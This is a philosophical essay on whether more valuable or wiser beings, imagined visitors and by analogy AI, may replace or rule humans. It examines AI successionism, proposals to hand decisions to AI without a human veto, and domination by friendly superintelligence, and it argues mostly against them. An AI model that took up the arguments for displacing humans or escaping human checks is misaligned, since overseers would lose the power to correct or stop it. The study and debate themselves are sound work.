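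The crew can compare the injuries by asking how much each loss matters to the patient who would suffer it, without adding them up. Losing a leg matters more to one patient than losing a toe does to the other. This works well enough for two humans, whose lives are alike, but it is harder for a person and a mouse, because death takes away everything that is good for the mouse, just as it does for the person. The unitarian would rescue the person because the person has more to lose, and that reason requires a scale that can measure both lives. Kahane sees no great conceptual difficulty here, since even if things are good or bad only for particular creatures, we can still compare how much difference they make overall.

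The visitors can also use such a scale to claim priority in a rescue. But the scale compares particular losses rather than kinds of creature. A visitor who wanted to demolish a family's house to improve his view of the sea would lose very little by going without the better view, whereas the family would lose their home.

Korsgaard's view is also a problem for anyone who wants to replace one population with a better one. If a trillion blissful visitors never exist, they miss nothing, so it is hard to say for whom their absence would be worse. Moore would have thought that a world with them in it might be better even if their absence would deprive nobody. The current argument over whether AI should succeed humanity depends heavily on whether Korsgaard or Moore is right.

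### The worthy successor

AI successionists believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it even if humans die out. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* gives this account, which comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of speciesism.

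Musk may have changed his view since then. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans.

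The entrepreneur Dan Faggella has done most to turn the idea into an argument. In September 2025 he organised a symposium in New York on how to create a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did the journalist Sigal Samuel, who wrote about the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). When Brad Carson, a former congressman, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

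Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. Consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, he argued, but humans may not be the best beings to carry it. An AI might take it much further and have blissful experiences and forms of moral value that humans could never imagine. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

1. Conscious experience and moral value are what make the universe worth having.
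2. A future of AI successors could contain far more of both than a human future.
3. We should bring about the future that contains the most value.
4. So we should let AI successors replace us if that is what it takes.

The first premise concerns intrinsic value and does not require a cosmic observer. In Kahane's terms, Faggella is asking us to consider everything, everywhere, and not only ourselves. Williams's objection therefore has little force against it, unless the successionists also claim that the universe itself wants to be full of intelligence. Some come close to claiming this. Samuel reports that Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, describes it as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Even if the universe did have such a drive, that would not make its results good, just as the universe's tendency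 towards heat death does not make heat death good.

The second premise depends on what the successors are like. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, more like a nation than a hive mind, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He points out that even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics, to build better paperclip machines. Unconscious successors would put out Faggella's flame, however intelligent they were.

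One guest at the symposium, a researcher at a major AI company, thought human extinction would be all right because the human spirit would live on in AIs, which have learned from human writing. This is a different argument, since leaving an influence may have value for the people who leave it but does not show that the future would contain more conscious experience.

### Replies to the successionists

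Samuel, whose own reply is close to Korsgaard's, asks to whom the successors would be more valuable. She says that value does not come from a cosmic vantage point because "it's always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to humans. Faggella could accept that all value is value to someone and answer that his successors would be someone, so their bliss would be good for them. To resist this, Samuel would also have to claim that beings who never exist miss nothing. Many philosophers reject that claim because it also seems to imply that the absence of all future human generations would be no loss to those generations.

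In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Nina Panickssery concedes to successionists that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, a preference she thinks biology has built into her. She likewise prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

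A commenter answered that he also has a biologically hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to ignore it. People can have a preference without endorsing it. Another commenter replied that the urge to hurt opponents undermines our other aims, whereas we can keep a preference for our own kind without giving up much else.

Panickssery's preference explains why she need not welcome a successor, but it does not give the successor a reason to spare her. She says it would be odd to expect other people to prefer her family to their own, and an AI could likewise prefer its own kind. But her family example supports a stronger conclusion than the one she draws from it. It would be just as wrong for a stranger with no feelings about her relatives to kill them and replace them with kinder people. The relatives' own claim to their lives explains this better than her love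 for them does.

She does accept one kind of succession, in which each generation produces and endorses the next. Humans might slowly become something very different in this way, as our ape ancestors became human. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. To most other animals, humans might be like the llamas. Wild mammals neither chose humans as their successors nor gave rise to them, but humans have taken over much of their land.

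In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the word "successionism" hides how many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to replace our species. Many of them reject AI successors because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, perhaps with their minds uploaded to computers. Cosmic value does not explain this preference, because if only the amount of value mattered, it would make no difference who enjoyed it.

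Other critics ask why successionism is spreading. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, observes that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that people can relieve the pain by seeing the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. If this is right, successionism could still be true, but its popularity among people who build AI is poor evidence for it, much as the popularity of human dominance among humans is poor evidence that human dominance is justified.

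Stewart (2025), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, asks whether AI might become a "digital species" with a rightful claim to lead the universe. He answers that humans have an overlooked advantage in the central nervous system and the emotions it makes possible. But this makes the human claim depend on winning a comparison, and if somebody built a machine with richer emotions than ours, Stewart's argument would seem to favour the machine. It is safer to deny that winning such a comparison gives anyone a right to lead the universe.

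### From "more valuable" to "entitled to displace"

The successionist argument depends mostly on its third premise, that we should bring about the future with the most value. By itself, this premise might only require us to build AIs and let them flourish, which they could do without replacing anyone because the universe is very large.

A commenter on Panickssery's post proposed dividing up the universe. People who want an ordinary good life for their families would get everything within 1 billion light years, and those with grander ambitions would get the rest, out to 45 billion. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the first group would get about one part in 91,000. A second commenter thought we could reach only about 10 billion light years, which would raise the first group's share to one part in 1,000. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing the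 future to AIs that pursue the good. It includes a similar bargain, in which current values would govern the space around us and distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible.

If some such bargain is possible, the successors could have at least 99.9 percent of the available space without displacing any humans. Replacing us would gain them at most the remaining 0.1 percent. Anyone who still wants to replace us therefore needs the stronger premise that an agent may displace others without their consent whenever this would produce more value, however much value it could produce elsewhere.

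Most people reject this premise in ordinary life. Suppose a musician would get far more out of your flat than you do, because she would fill it with friends and write wonderful songs there, while you mostly watch television. The world might well be better if she had the flat, but she may not take it without your consent. You might decide to give it to her, and humans might likewise decide to have no more children and leave the Earth to AIs. The AIs would then need no right to displace anyone. Without such a decision, the greater value of their lives gives them no more right to the Earth than the musician has to your flat.

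Successionists could reply that far more is at stake than a flat. Many people who believe in side constraints allow exceptions in terrible emergencies, such as an exploding reactor. But leaving humans a thousandth of the universe isn't an emergency, because the AIs that might have lived there would never exist and so would not suffer or die. The reply would be stronger if consciousness could survive only in machines, but then humans would be dying out anyway. Panickssery agrees that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

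The stronger premise does not particularly favour the superior either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, discuss the worry that if sentience gives a being moral standing, and insects or AI systems are sentient, we might have to sacrifice humans for them. A single ant may have very little welfare, but there are a great many ants. If enough of them contained more total value than humanity does, anyone who accepts the premise would have to permit clearing away our cities for the ants' sake.

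People who find this absurd often rely on the same premise. A common defence of turning forests into farms and suburbs is that the human lives there are worth more than the animal lives they replace. That may be true, but the musician's songs may also be worth more than your television. Defenders of the suburb need a further reason, such as that people need somewhere to live, or that animals lack the kind of claim to their homes that you have to your flat.

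A milder view would keep humans alive and put AI in charge of them. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls this "handoverism" and reports that it is common among people who work on AI safety but extremely unpopular with the public. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting a man at a big AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The man said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and it was better than everyone dying. Neither predicting AI rule nor preferring it to extinction gives the AI a right to rule.

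Cosmic value supports handover even less than it supports replacement. A population of blissful AIs might add a great deal of value to the universe just by existing, but they could do that without governing anyone. Unless it is good in itself for the higher to rule the lower, as believers in the Great Chain of Being might have thought, putting AI in charge makes the world better only if the AI governs well.

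## Whether better judgement or good intentions give a right to rule

The visitors could accept that a human life counts for as much as one of theirs and offer to govern well, claiming only that they know better how to run human affairs. Williams imagined aliens who managed humans benevolently in much this way. Under such visitors there might be no wars or famines, and nobody would die because a doctor misread a scan.

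People have often made similar claims about other people. In the *Politics*, Aristotle held that tame animals are better off under human rule because it keeps them safe, and that some humans are slaves by nature and also benefit from having a master. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers to rule others for their own good. But the visitors might be as wise and kind as they say, so we still need to ask whether wisdom and kindness would give them a right to rule.

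### Raz on when to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how better judgement could give someone authority. According to his "normal justification thesis", from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a person normally has authority over someone who would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

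Suppose you are crossing a glacier with a guide. You already have a reason to avoid crevasses, and she is much better than you at spotting them. You can tell safe snow from unsafe snow 70 percent of the time, and she can do it 95 percent of the time. If you always obey her, you will be right as often as she is. If you overrule her whenever you disagree, you will be right only 70 percent of the time, because you will always be acting on your own judgement. Raz concluded that a legitimate directive replaces your own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more reason to weigh.

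On Raz's thesis, visitors who were right about public policy 95 percent of the time would seem to have authority over humans who were right 70 percent of the time, but only when following their orders helped us act on reasons we already had. However much the visitors knew about spaceports, they would have no authority to order us to build one for them unless we already had a reason to build it. Raz counts moral duties among a person's reasons, so an authority may make you pay for a hospital you will never use. If humans had a duty to serve the visitors, the visitors could order us to fulfil it, but they would first have to show that we had this duty.

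Authority of this kind also varies from person to person and from subject to subject. Raz thought a government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist about the safety of drugs, even if it had authority over her in other matters. Similarly, visitors who understood epidemics better than any human does might have authority over our quarantines but not over our poetry. Raz also thought that in some matters it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide correctly. Visitors might choose better spouses for people than people choose for themselves, but few people would think they had a duty to marry the visitors' choice. Many people think that deciding for themselves is also more important than deciding correctly in some political matters.

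### Estlund on experts and bosses

The political philosopher David Estlund doubts that expertise, even when proven, gives anyone a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he imagines replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If your sister is a dietitian, she may know much better than you what you should eat, and you may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to lock your fridge. Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that someone has authority because they know better.

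Raz could answer that dinner is one of the matters people should decide for themselves. But this doesn't help with taxes or war, which someone has to decide for everybody. Estlund holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view ("qualified" ones, in his terms). He accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but argues that nobody may rule just because they are wise, since reasonable people disagree about who the wise are.

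This reply is weaker against the visitors. If they had correctly forecast every earthquake and recession for fifty years, no one could reasonably deny that they were good at forecasting. But governments also have to decide what to do with a forecast. Suppose the visitors predict that moving everyone out of villages and into cities would lengthen the average life by two years. Reasonable people can believe the forecast and still disagree about whether two years are worth the loss of the villages.

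Estlund allows for authority without actual consent. In one of his examples, a flight attendant orders a passenger, Joe, to help the injured after a crash, and Joe refuses. Estlund argues that because Joe was wrong to refuse, he is as bound to obey as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. Visitors who took charge of evacuating the coasts before an asteroid strike could make the same argument, since it would probably be wrong to refuse to cooperate. It is much harder to see why humans would be wrong to refuse to live under them forever.

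### The kind master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, humans would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were fond of us. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, which holds that you are free only if nobody dominates you. One agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that it can interfere without regard to the opinions of the people affected or to their interests as they see them.

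An enslaved man can do as he likes if his master is too fond of him to give orders. On the more familiar "negative" view of liberty, you are free as long as nobody actually stops you, so this man seems to be free. On Pettit's view he is not, because he can do as he likes only while the master's mood lasts. A tax inspector, by contrast, interferes with you every year but does not dominate you, provided that the law limits what she can take and you can challenge her decisions.

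Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test" of freedom, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without having to bow and scrape. Sparrow thinks humans would fail it under a superintelligence because they would have a strong incentive to pander to their superiors, just as cats and dogs work to please the people who feed them. They would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how those superiors might react.

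Sparrow considers an AI that asked us what we wanted and listened to our deliberations before it acted. He replies that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do and the public must be able to check them if the justification fails. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but people who write about superintelligence generally assume that it could thwart any attempt to limit its power. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but he sees the prospect as a threat. If AI research might produce a superintelligence, he thinks we should reconsider whether to do it at all.

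The hardest case for Sparrow is a ruler whose good behaviour is certain. Suppose the visitors had never mistreated anyone, and we knew that they never would. Sparrow replies that we would still be at their mercy, because they could mistreat us if they wanted to. He thinks we would be free only if they were unable to act against us, presumably because they could never want to. But he is unsure whether a being with such limits on its desires would be a genuine agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that you are still an agent even though you are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun.

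Sparrow's standard also seems too strict for human governments. In most democracies, the armed forces could seize power if enough of their members wanted to, so citizens depend on soldiers being reliably unwilling. If the ability to take over were enough for domination, hardly anyone in a country with an army would be free. Still, a general who attempts a coup takes risks that the visitors would not face from us. Other officers may resist him, workers may strike, and he may end up in prison.

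The visitors might face a risk from one another. Arnold and Harris, whom Luck quotes, define power over someone as arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules or procedures reliably give that person control over its use. Suppose one group of visitors commanded the fleet, and another ran a court that could disable the fleet's engines whenever a human won a case. Any human with a good case could then stop the fleet, even though no human could defeat it. This would remove much of the domination but not all, since the two groups might make a deal. Small minorities in democracies face a similar danger if the majority stops caring about their rights.

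Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but denies that this must be bad. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI with power over us could stop the attack, but one that could never act against human interests would not. Luck thinks the AI that can interfere is better overall. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while a good enough agent is still able to interfere when it is right to. People who hope there is a God already seem to want something like this, because God could interfere with anyone at any time.

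Luck's example is a good argument that somebody should be able to stop an atrocity. It doesn't follow that anyone should have unchecked power over us, just as needing a police force doesn't mean the police should answer to nobody. His reasoning also applies to cases closer to home than a galactic war. Visitors to Earth could use it to justify closing every slaughterhouse, and humans who complained about their lost freedom would have to explain why the pigs' interests didn't justify interfering.

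### What the ants would want

Benevolent rulers also need to know what is good for their subjects. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer shows how difficult this could be by imagining humans who are devoted to ants and try to do what the ants would want, according to the ants' own concepts. These humans serve the ants rather than rule them, but benevolent rulers would face a similar gap in understanding.

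In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study the world, so they don't know what to do when a disease destroys the colonies. In the second, the humans can act more independently, and they find killing anteaters so satisfying that they breed them on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them.

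In some of the later memoirs, the humans discover that a fungus causes the disease. If they are only allowed to give advice, they can't make the ants understand infection. If they are only allowed to act in ways that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal drug. Many colonies die in both cases.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. After some controversy, it decides that the ants would probably want some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that those ants could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer is not sure the Council's question makes sense, because ants that understood such things would have to be very different creatures.

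The visitors would have a similar problem. If they did only what we could understand, much of their better judgement would go unused. If they went further, they would be acting on their own idea of our good, and we could not check whether they had got it right. Unlike the ants, we can often recognise a good result without understanding the method. Eighteenth-century parents knew nothing about viruses, but they could see whether a child survived smallpox. Other results would be harder to judge. Humans put aboard a very fast spaceship, for example, might not know whether it was good for them.

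Conitzer thinks that if there are moral facts, we might be more comfortable leaving ourselves in the hands of a superintelligence, because it would be more likely than we are to discover them. But visitors who were right about morality could still be very bad for us because, as Conitzer adds, the right thing to do might be to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

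### The case for handing over

Some people are willing to take that risk with AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, wrote this personal post while a visiting scholar at Forethought. He thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people because developers can aim for compassion and honesty, whereas evolution did not select for them. He also thinks AIs could be much cleverer than people and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change.

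Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to keep changing their values in response to good moral arguments, because past societies made terrible moral mistakes and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. Bentham's Bulldog does not propose handing control to current systems, and thinks people should wait for strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, have stable preferences, are good at philosophy, and have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company.

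One objection is that handing power to digital minds would disenfranchise humans. The post replies that we already hand power to elected representatives and do not let children vote. Digital minds might also vastly outnumber humans, and human rulers might neglect them. One way to hand over power would therefore be to give digital minds political rights and let them outvote us.

Elected representatives are a poor comparison because voters can dismiss them, and so are children, because they grow up and get the vote. The proposal to give digital minds political rights is more persuasive, but it no longer depends on their having better judgement. They would prevail because there were so many of them, each with an equal claim to be heard even if it were foolish.

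The post also rejects a human veto over the AIs' decisions, comparing it to letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. This is a good objection if winning is the only aim, but a beginner may reasonably prefer losing her own game to watching Carlsen win it for her, and humans also have to decide which goals to pursue. Bentham's Bulldog does think that an early handover should ideally include a legal process for humans to take back control. This would answer part of Sparrow's objection, provided the AIs still obeyed the law when they were sure the humans were making a mistake.

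### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, thought humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view pointed to self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all.

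The report also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said that people would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI, but that in many cases humans would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

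Rival executives supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". The governor of Maryland, Wes Moore, appealed to Genesis and said God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

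Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He opposed letting AI govern society, but thought it was desirable in many cases to let AI complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

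He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction is much like Estlund's distinction between experts and bosses. If your car drives itself, you still choose where it goes, and you can sell it. A ban on human driving would be an exercise of political power, however many lives it saved. But humans could end up with little control by delegating one decision after another, even if each delegation was sensible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. Ministers might then keep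 all their legal powers without understanding what they were signing.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will take over companies and governing bodies. He thinks people accept this because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argues that believers in the consensus would once have expected AI with today's abilities to displace far more people than it has. He admits that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

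On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Sparrow has a similar worry about friendly AI, but he doubts that the research should continue, while Altman and Brockman think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

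### Four tests for a benevolent ruler

From these arguments we can draw four tests for anyone who claims a right to rule others because they would do it well:

1. The weaker party must benefit, judged by its own good and not by the ruler's.
2. The ruler's power must be necessary, so that no gentler arrangement would provide the same benefit.
3. The weaker party must consent or, if it cannot, something else must stand in for its consent, such as the judgement of an independent trustee.
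4. The ruler must be accountable to someone who can stop any abuse, preferably the weaker party itself.

Explaining itself well is not enough to give a ruler the right to rule. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* proposes that a superintelligent AI should be able to give a coherent moral justification for how it treats weaker agents. Such a justification would be evidence of reflection, but a clever enough agent could give one for almost anything.

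Factory farming fails all four tests. A chicken raised for meat gets food, warmth and protection from foxes, but it often grows so fast that it has trouble walking, and it is usually slaughtered within about two months, though it could have lived for years. The farm could provide food and warmth without killing the bird. No independent trustee would agree to the arrangement on the bird's behalf. Inspectors may punish a farmer who breaks welfare rules, but the rules permit the slaughter.

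Farmers could fairly reply that they never claimed to keep chickens for the chickens' benefit. Thrasymachus says in Plato's *Republic* that shepherds fatten their sheep for their own good and their masters'. But farmers who give this reply need a different justification, such as that people have to eat.

A good dog owner does much better. The owner gives the dog meals, company and medical care, and can't protect it from traffic or rabies just by giving it advice. The dog can't consent to a vaccination, but a trustee who cared only about the dog would agree to one. A neighbour can report cruelty, and in many countries a court can take the dog away. By Pettit's standard the owner still dominates the dog, and Sparrow thinks even a pet that is free to roam the house is enslaved. But many dogs would soon starve or get run over if their owners gave up all power over them.

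Luck cites Anca Gheaus's view that parents should dominate their children as little as they can while still caring for them properly. This seems a sensible rule for pets too. It would allow locking the garden gate, but not breeding pugs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

Dogs depend on their owners largely because people bred them to live with people. If dependence always justified power, the visitors could justify ruling humans by breeding them to be unable to feed themselves. Nobody should be able to justify their power by a need they created in order to gain that power. But someone who adopts a stray did not create its dependence, and is right to look after it.

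Benevolent visitors would pass the first test if they cured malaria and prevented wars, as long as they treated our wish to run our own lives as part of our good. They would find it harder than dog owners do to show that their power is necessary, because humans can take advice. The visitors could publish a cure for malaria, for example. They would need power over us only where advice was likely to fail, such as when two governments were about to start a nuclear war.

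Humans can also answer for themselves, so the visitors would have to ask us rather than rely on a trustee as dog owners do. A majority vote would not show consent from people who voted no or from those not yet born. This is a reason to limit any agreement to a fixed period. In an emergency, normative consent might be enough.

Accountability is the hardest test for the visitors, since the abilities that would make them good rulers would also make them almost impossible to remove. Dividing power among them would help, as would keeping them out of most of human life, so that less depended on their goodwill. Visitors who disabled the missiles and then went home would have a good justification. If they wanted to stay and choose our governments, they would need our agreement, and we would need a reliable way to withdraw it.

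## Whether the pursuit of survival needs any justification

The visitors could also decline to justify themselves. They might say that they want to survive and spread, as every species does, and are strong enough to take the room they need, without claiming to matter more than humans or to govern better. On this deflationary account, dominance needs no claim to superiority. People often defend eating pigs in the same way, by pointing out that nobody asks lions to justify eating zebras.

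### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers to Melos, a small island colonised by Spartans, which had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. The Athenian historian Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue, quoted here from an English translation reproduced by Fordham University. The Athenian envoys say they won't bother with "specious pretences", such as claiming a right to their empire because they defeated the Persians. They say that right is only in question between equals in power, while "the strong do what they ...". They add that men rule wherever they can by a necessary law of their nature, and that the Melians would do the same if they had the power.

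The Athenian envoys say that right has no place in dealings between unequals. TheCollector's *Does Might Make Right?* follows a common reading in which they argue that might makes right, so that the Athenians have a right to treat the Melians however they wish, but the envoys don't claim such a right. If the visitors claimed that power gives them a right, they would be offering a justification, and humans could ask how power produces a right. Humans would have no justification to refute if the visitors took the envoys' position instead, but the visitors could not then accuse human rebels of doing wrong.

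Since the envoys would not discuss justice, the Melians appealed to Athenian interests. They said that the ability to invoke fairness when in danger was a "common protection" that Athens would need if it ever fell. The envoys were content to take that risk. When Melos eventually surrendered, the Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists there.

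Eleven years later, Athens lost its fleet and faced defeat. According to Xenophon's *Hellenica*, the Athenians lay awake fearing that they would suffer what they had done to the Melians. Some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy the city. The Spartans refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece when it was in greatest danger. They may have had strategic motives too, but the reason they gave was much like one the Athenian envoys at Melos had dismissed as a pretence.

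The Melian argument works only on those who might one day be weak. The visitors would have little to fear from humans, but they might worry about meeting someone stronger than themselves.

### Power as a source of right

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that power could give a right to rule. He held that without a government, everyone has a right to everything, including ruling everybody else. He used "right" to mean only a liberty, the absence of any obligation to hold back. But he thought people are similar enough in strength that even a weak man can kill a strong one by stealth. If everyone acted on their right to everything, there would be war, so it is safer for them to give it up and appoint a sovereign.

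In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature* (Standard Ebooks), a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes considers someone whose power nobody could resist. He would have no reason to give up his natural right to rule, so dominion over everyone else would belong to him simply because of his power.

Hobbes thought God's right to rule came from his power, not from his having created us. When Job complains that he is suffering although he is innocent, God asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and doesn't accuse him of any sin. Hobbes adds that God could justly have afflicted Adam even if Adam had never sinned, as he afflicts other living creatures that cannot sin.

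Visitors with irresistible power could make the same argument, but it would give them only a liberty. Even if they had no duty to leave us alone, it would not follow that we had a duty to obey them.

Elsewhere in *Leviathan*, Hobbes defends conquest as a means of survival. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would gladly live within modest bounds, but they could not survive for long by only defending themselves. Since they have to expand too, Hobbes says that this increase in their dominion "ought to be allowed". The people they conquer could at least understand this reason. But it applies to rivals who can hurt each other. Farmers don't keep pigs in sheds to protect themselves from attack, and the stronger the visitors were, the less they would need to rule us for their own safety.

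The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, in *A Theologico-Political Treatise* (1670), gave every individual, however weak, a right to pursue its own survival. He wrote that big fish eat little fish "by sovereign natural right", and that every individual has a right to do whatever it has the power to do. He applied this to humans too, whether sane or mad. In his view, natural right forbids only what nobody wants to do and nobody can do.

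John Grey, in *The Metaphysics of Natural Right in Spinoza*, remarks that many people will find Spinoza's account of right unacceptable even if a right is just a permission. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Political Philosophy* presents him as a critic of ordinary ideas about right and duty, so he may be redefining "right" rather than praising the strong. In his sense, saying that the visitors conquered the Earth by right just means that they conquered it.

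For Spinoza, a right also lasts only as long as the power behind it. If a robber makes you promise to hand over your goods, you may pretend to agree and then break your word as soon as you can. Humans who swore obedience to the visitors could break their oath in the same way, and a sow would have a right to bite the farmer. Spinoza still thought people would be much better off following reason and defending their neighbours' rights as their own, because people are miserable without one another's help. That reason might not apply to the visitors, since they might not need our help.

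### Refusing to talk about right

The German philosopher Max Stirner thought of rights as "spooks", imaginary things that people allow to rule them. In *The Ego and Its Own* (1844), he wrote that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Hobbes similarly thought that the notions of right and wrong had no place in the war of everyone against everyone.

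In *The Genealogy of Morals* (1887; English translation on Project Gutenberg), Friedrich Nietzsche argues that it is a mistake to blame the strong at all. He describes lambs that resent the great birds of prey and call them evil. He finds their resentment unsurprising, but no reason to blame the birds. The birds bear the lambs no grudge and even like them, since "nothing is tastier than a tender lamb". He says it is absurd to demand that strength not express itself as strength, just as it is absurd to demand that weakness express itself as strength.

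Nietzsche thinks language misleads us here. We say that lightning flashes, as though the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did. In the same way, we imagine that a neutral self lies behind a strong man's actions and could have chosen to be weak. According to Nietzsche, the weak cling to this belief because it lets them hold the strong responsible and treat their own inability to hit back as a virtue.

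He is right about the birds, since an eagle can't live on grass or consider whether it ought to. Humans can live without meat, and we don't have to believe in a neutral self to hold them responsible for eating it. It may be enough that arguments sometimes change what they do. In *Dominion*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Aeon, Hugh Desmond mentions studies in which students bought about a quarter less meat in their cafeterias after a course on animal ethics. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond the semester. Visitors who could follow an argument would be more like the students than the eagle.

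Nietzsche also offers little support to anyone who defends dominance as necessary for survival. The strong in his account want to overpower others and become their masters, which is much more than they need to stay alive.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that the strong have some duties to the weak, but not duties of justice. He thought the rules of justice, such as those about property and promises, exist only because they are useful to society. If everyone had more than enough of everything, nobody would have thought of property. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will save them, regardless of who owned it.

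Hume then imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, even "upon the highest provocation". He concluded that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that strictly speaking we would be under no restraint of justice. They would have to give up anything we wanted, and our compassion would be their only protection. Hume thought this would not be a society, because a society requires some degree of equality. Rules of justice would be useless, since using our power over these creatures would never inconvenience us.

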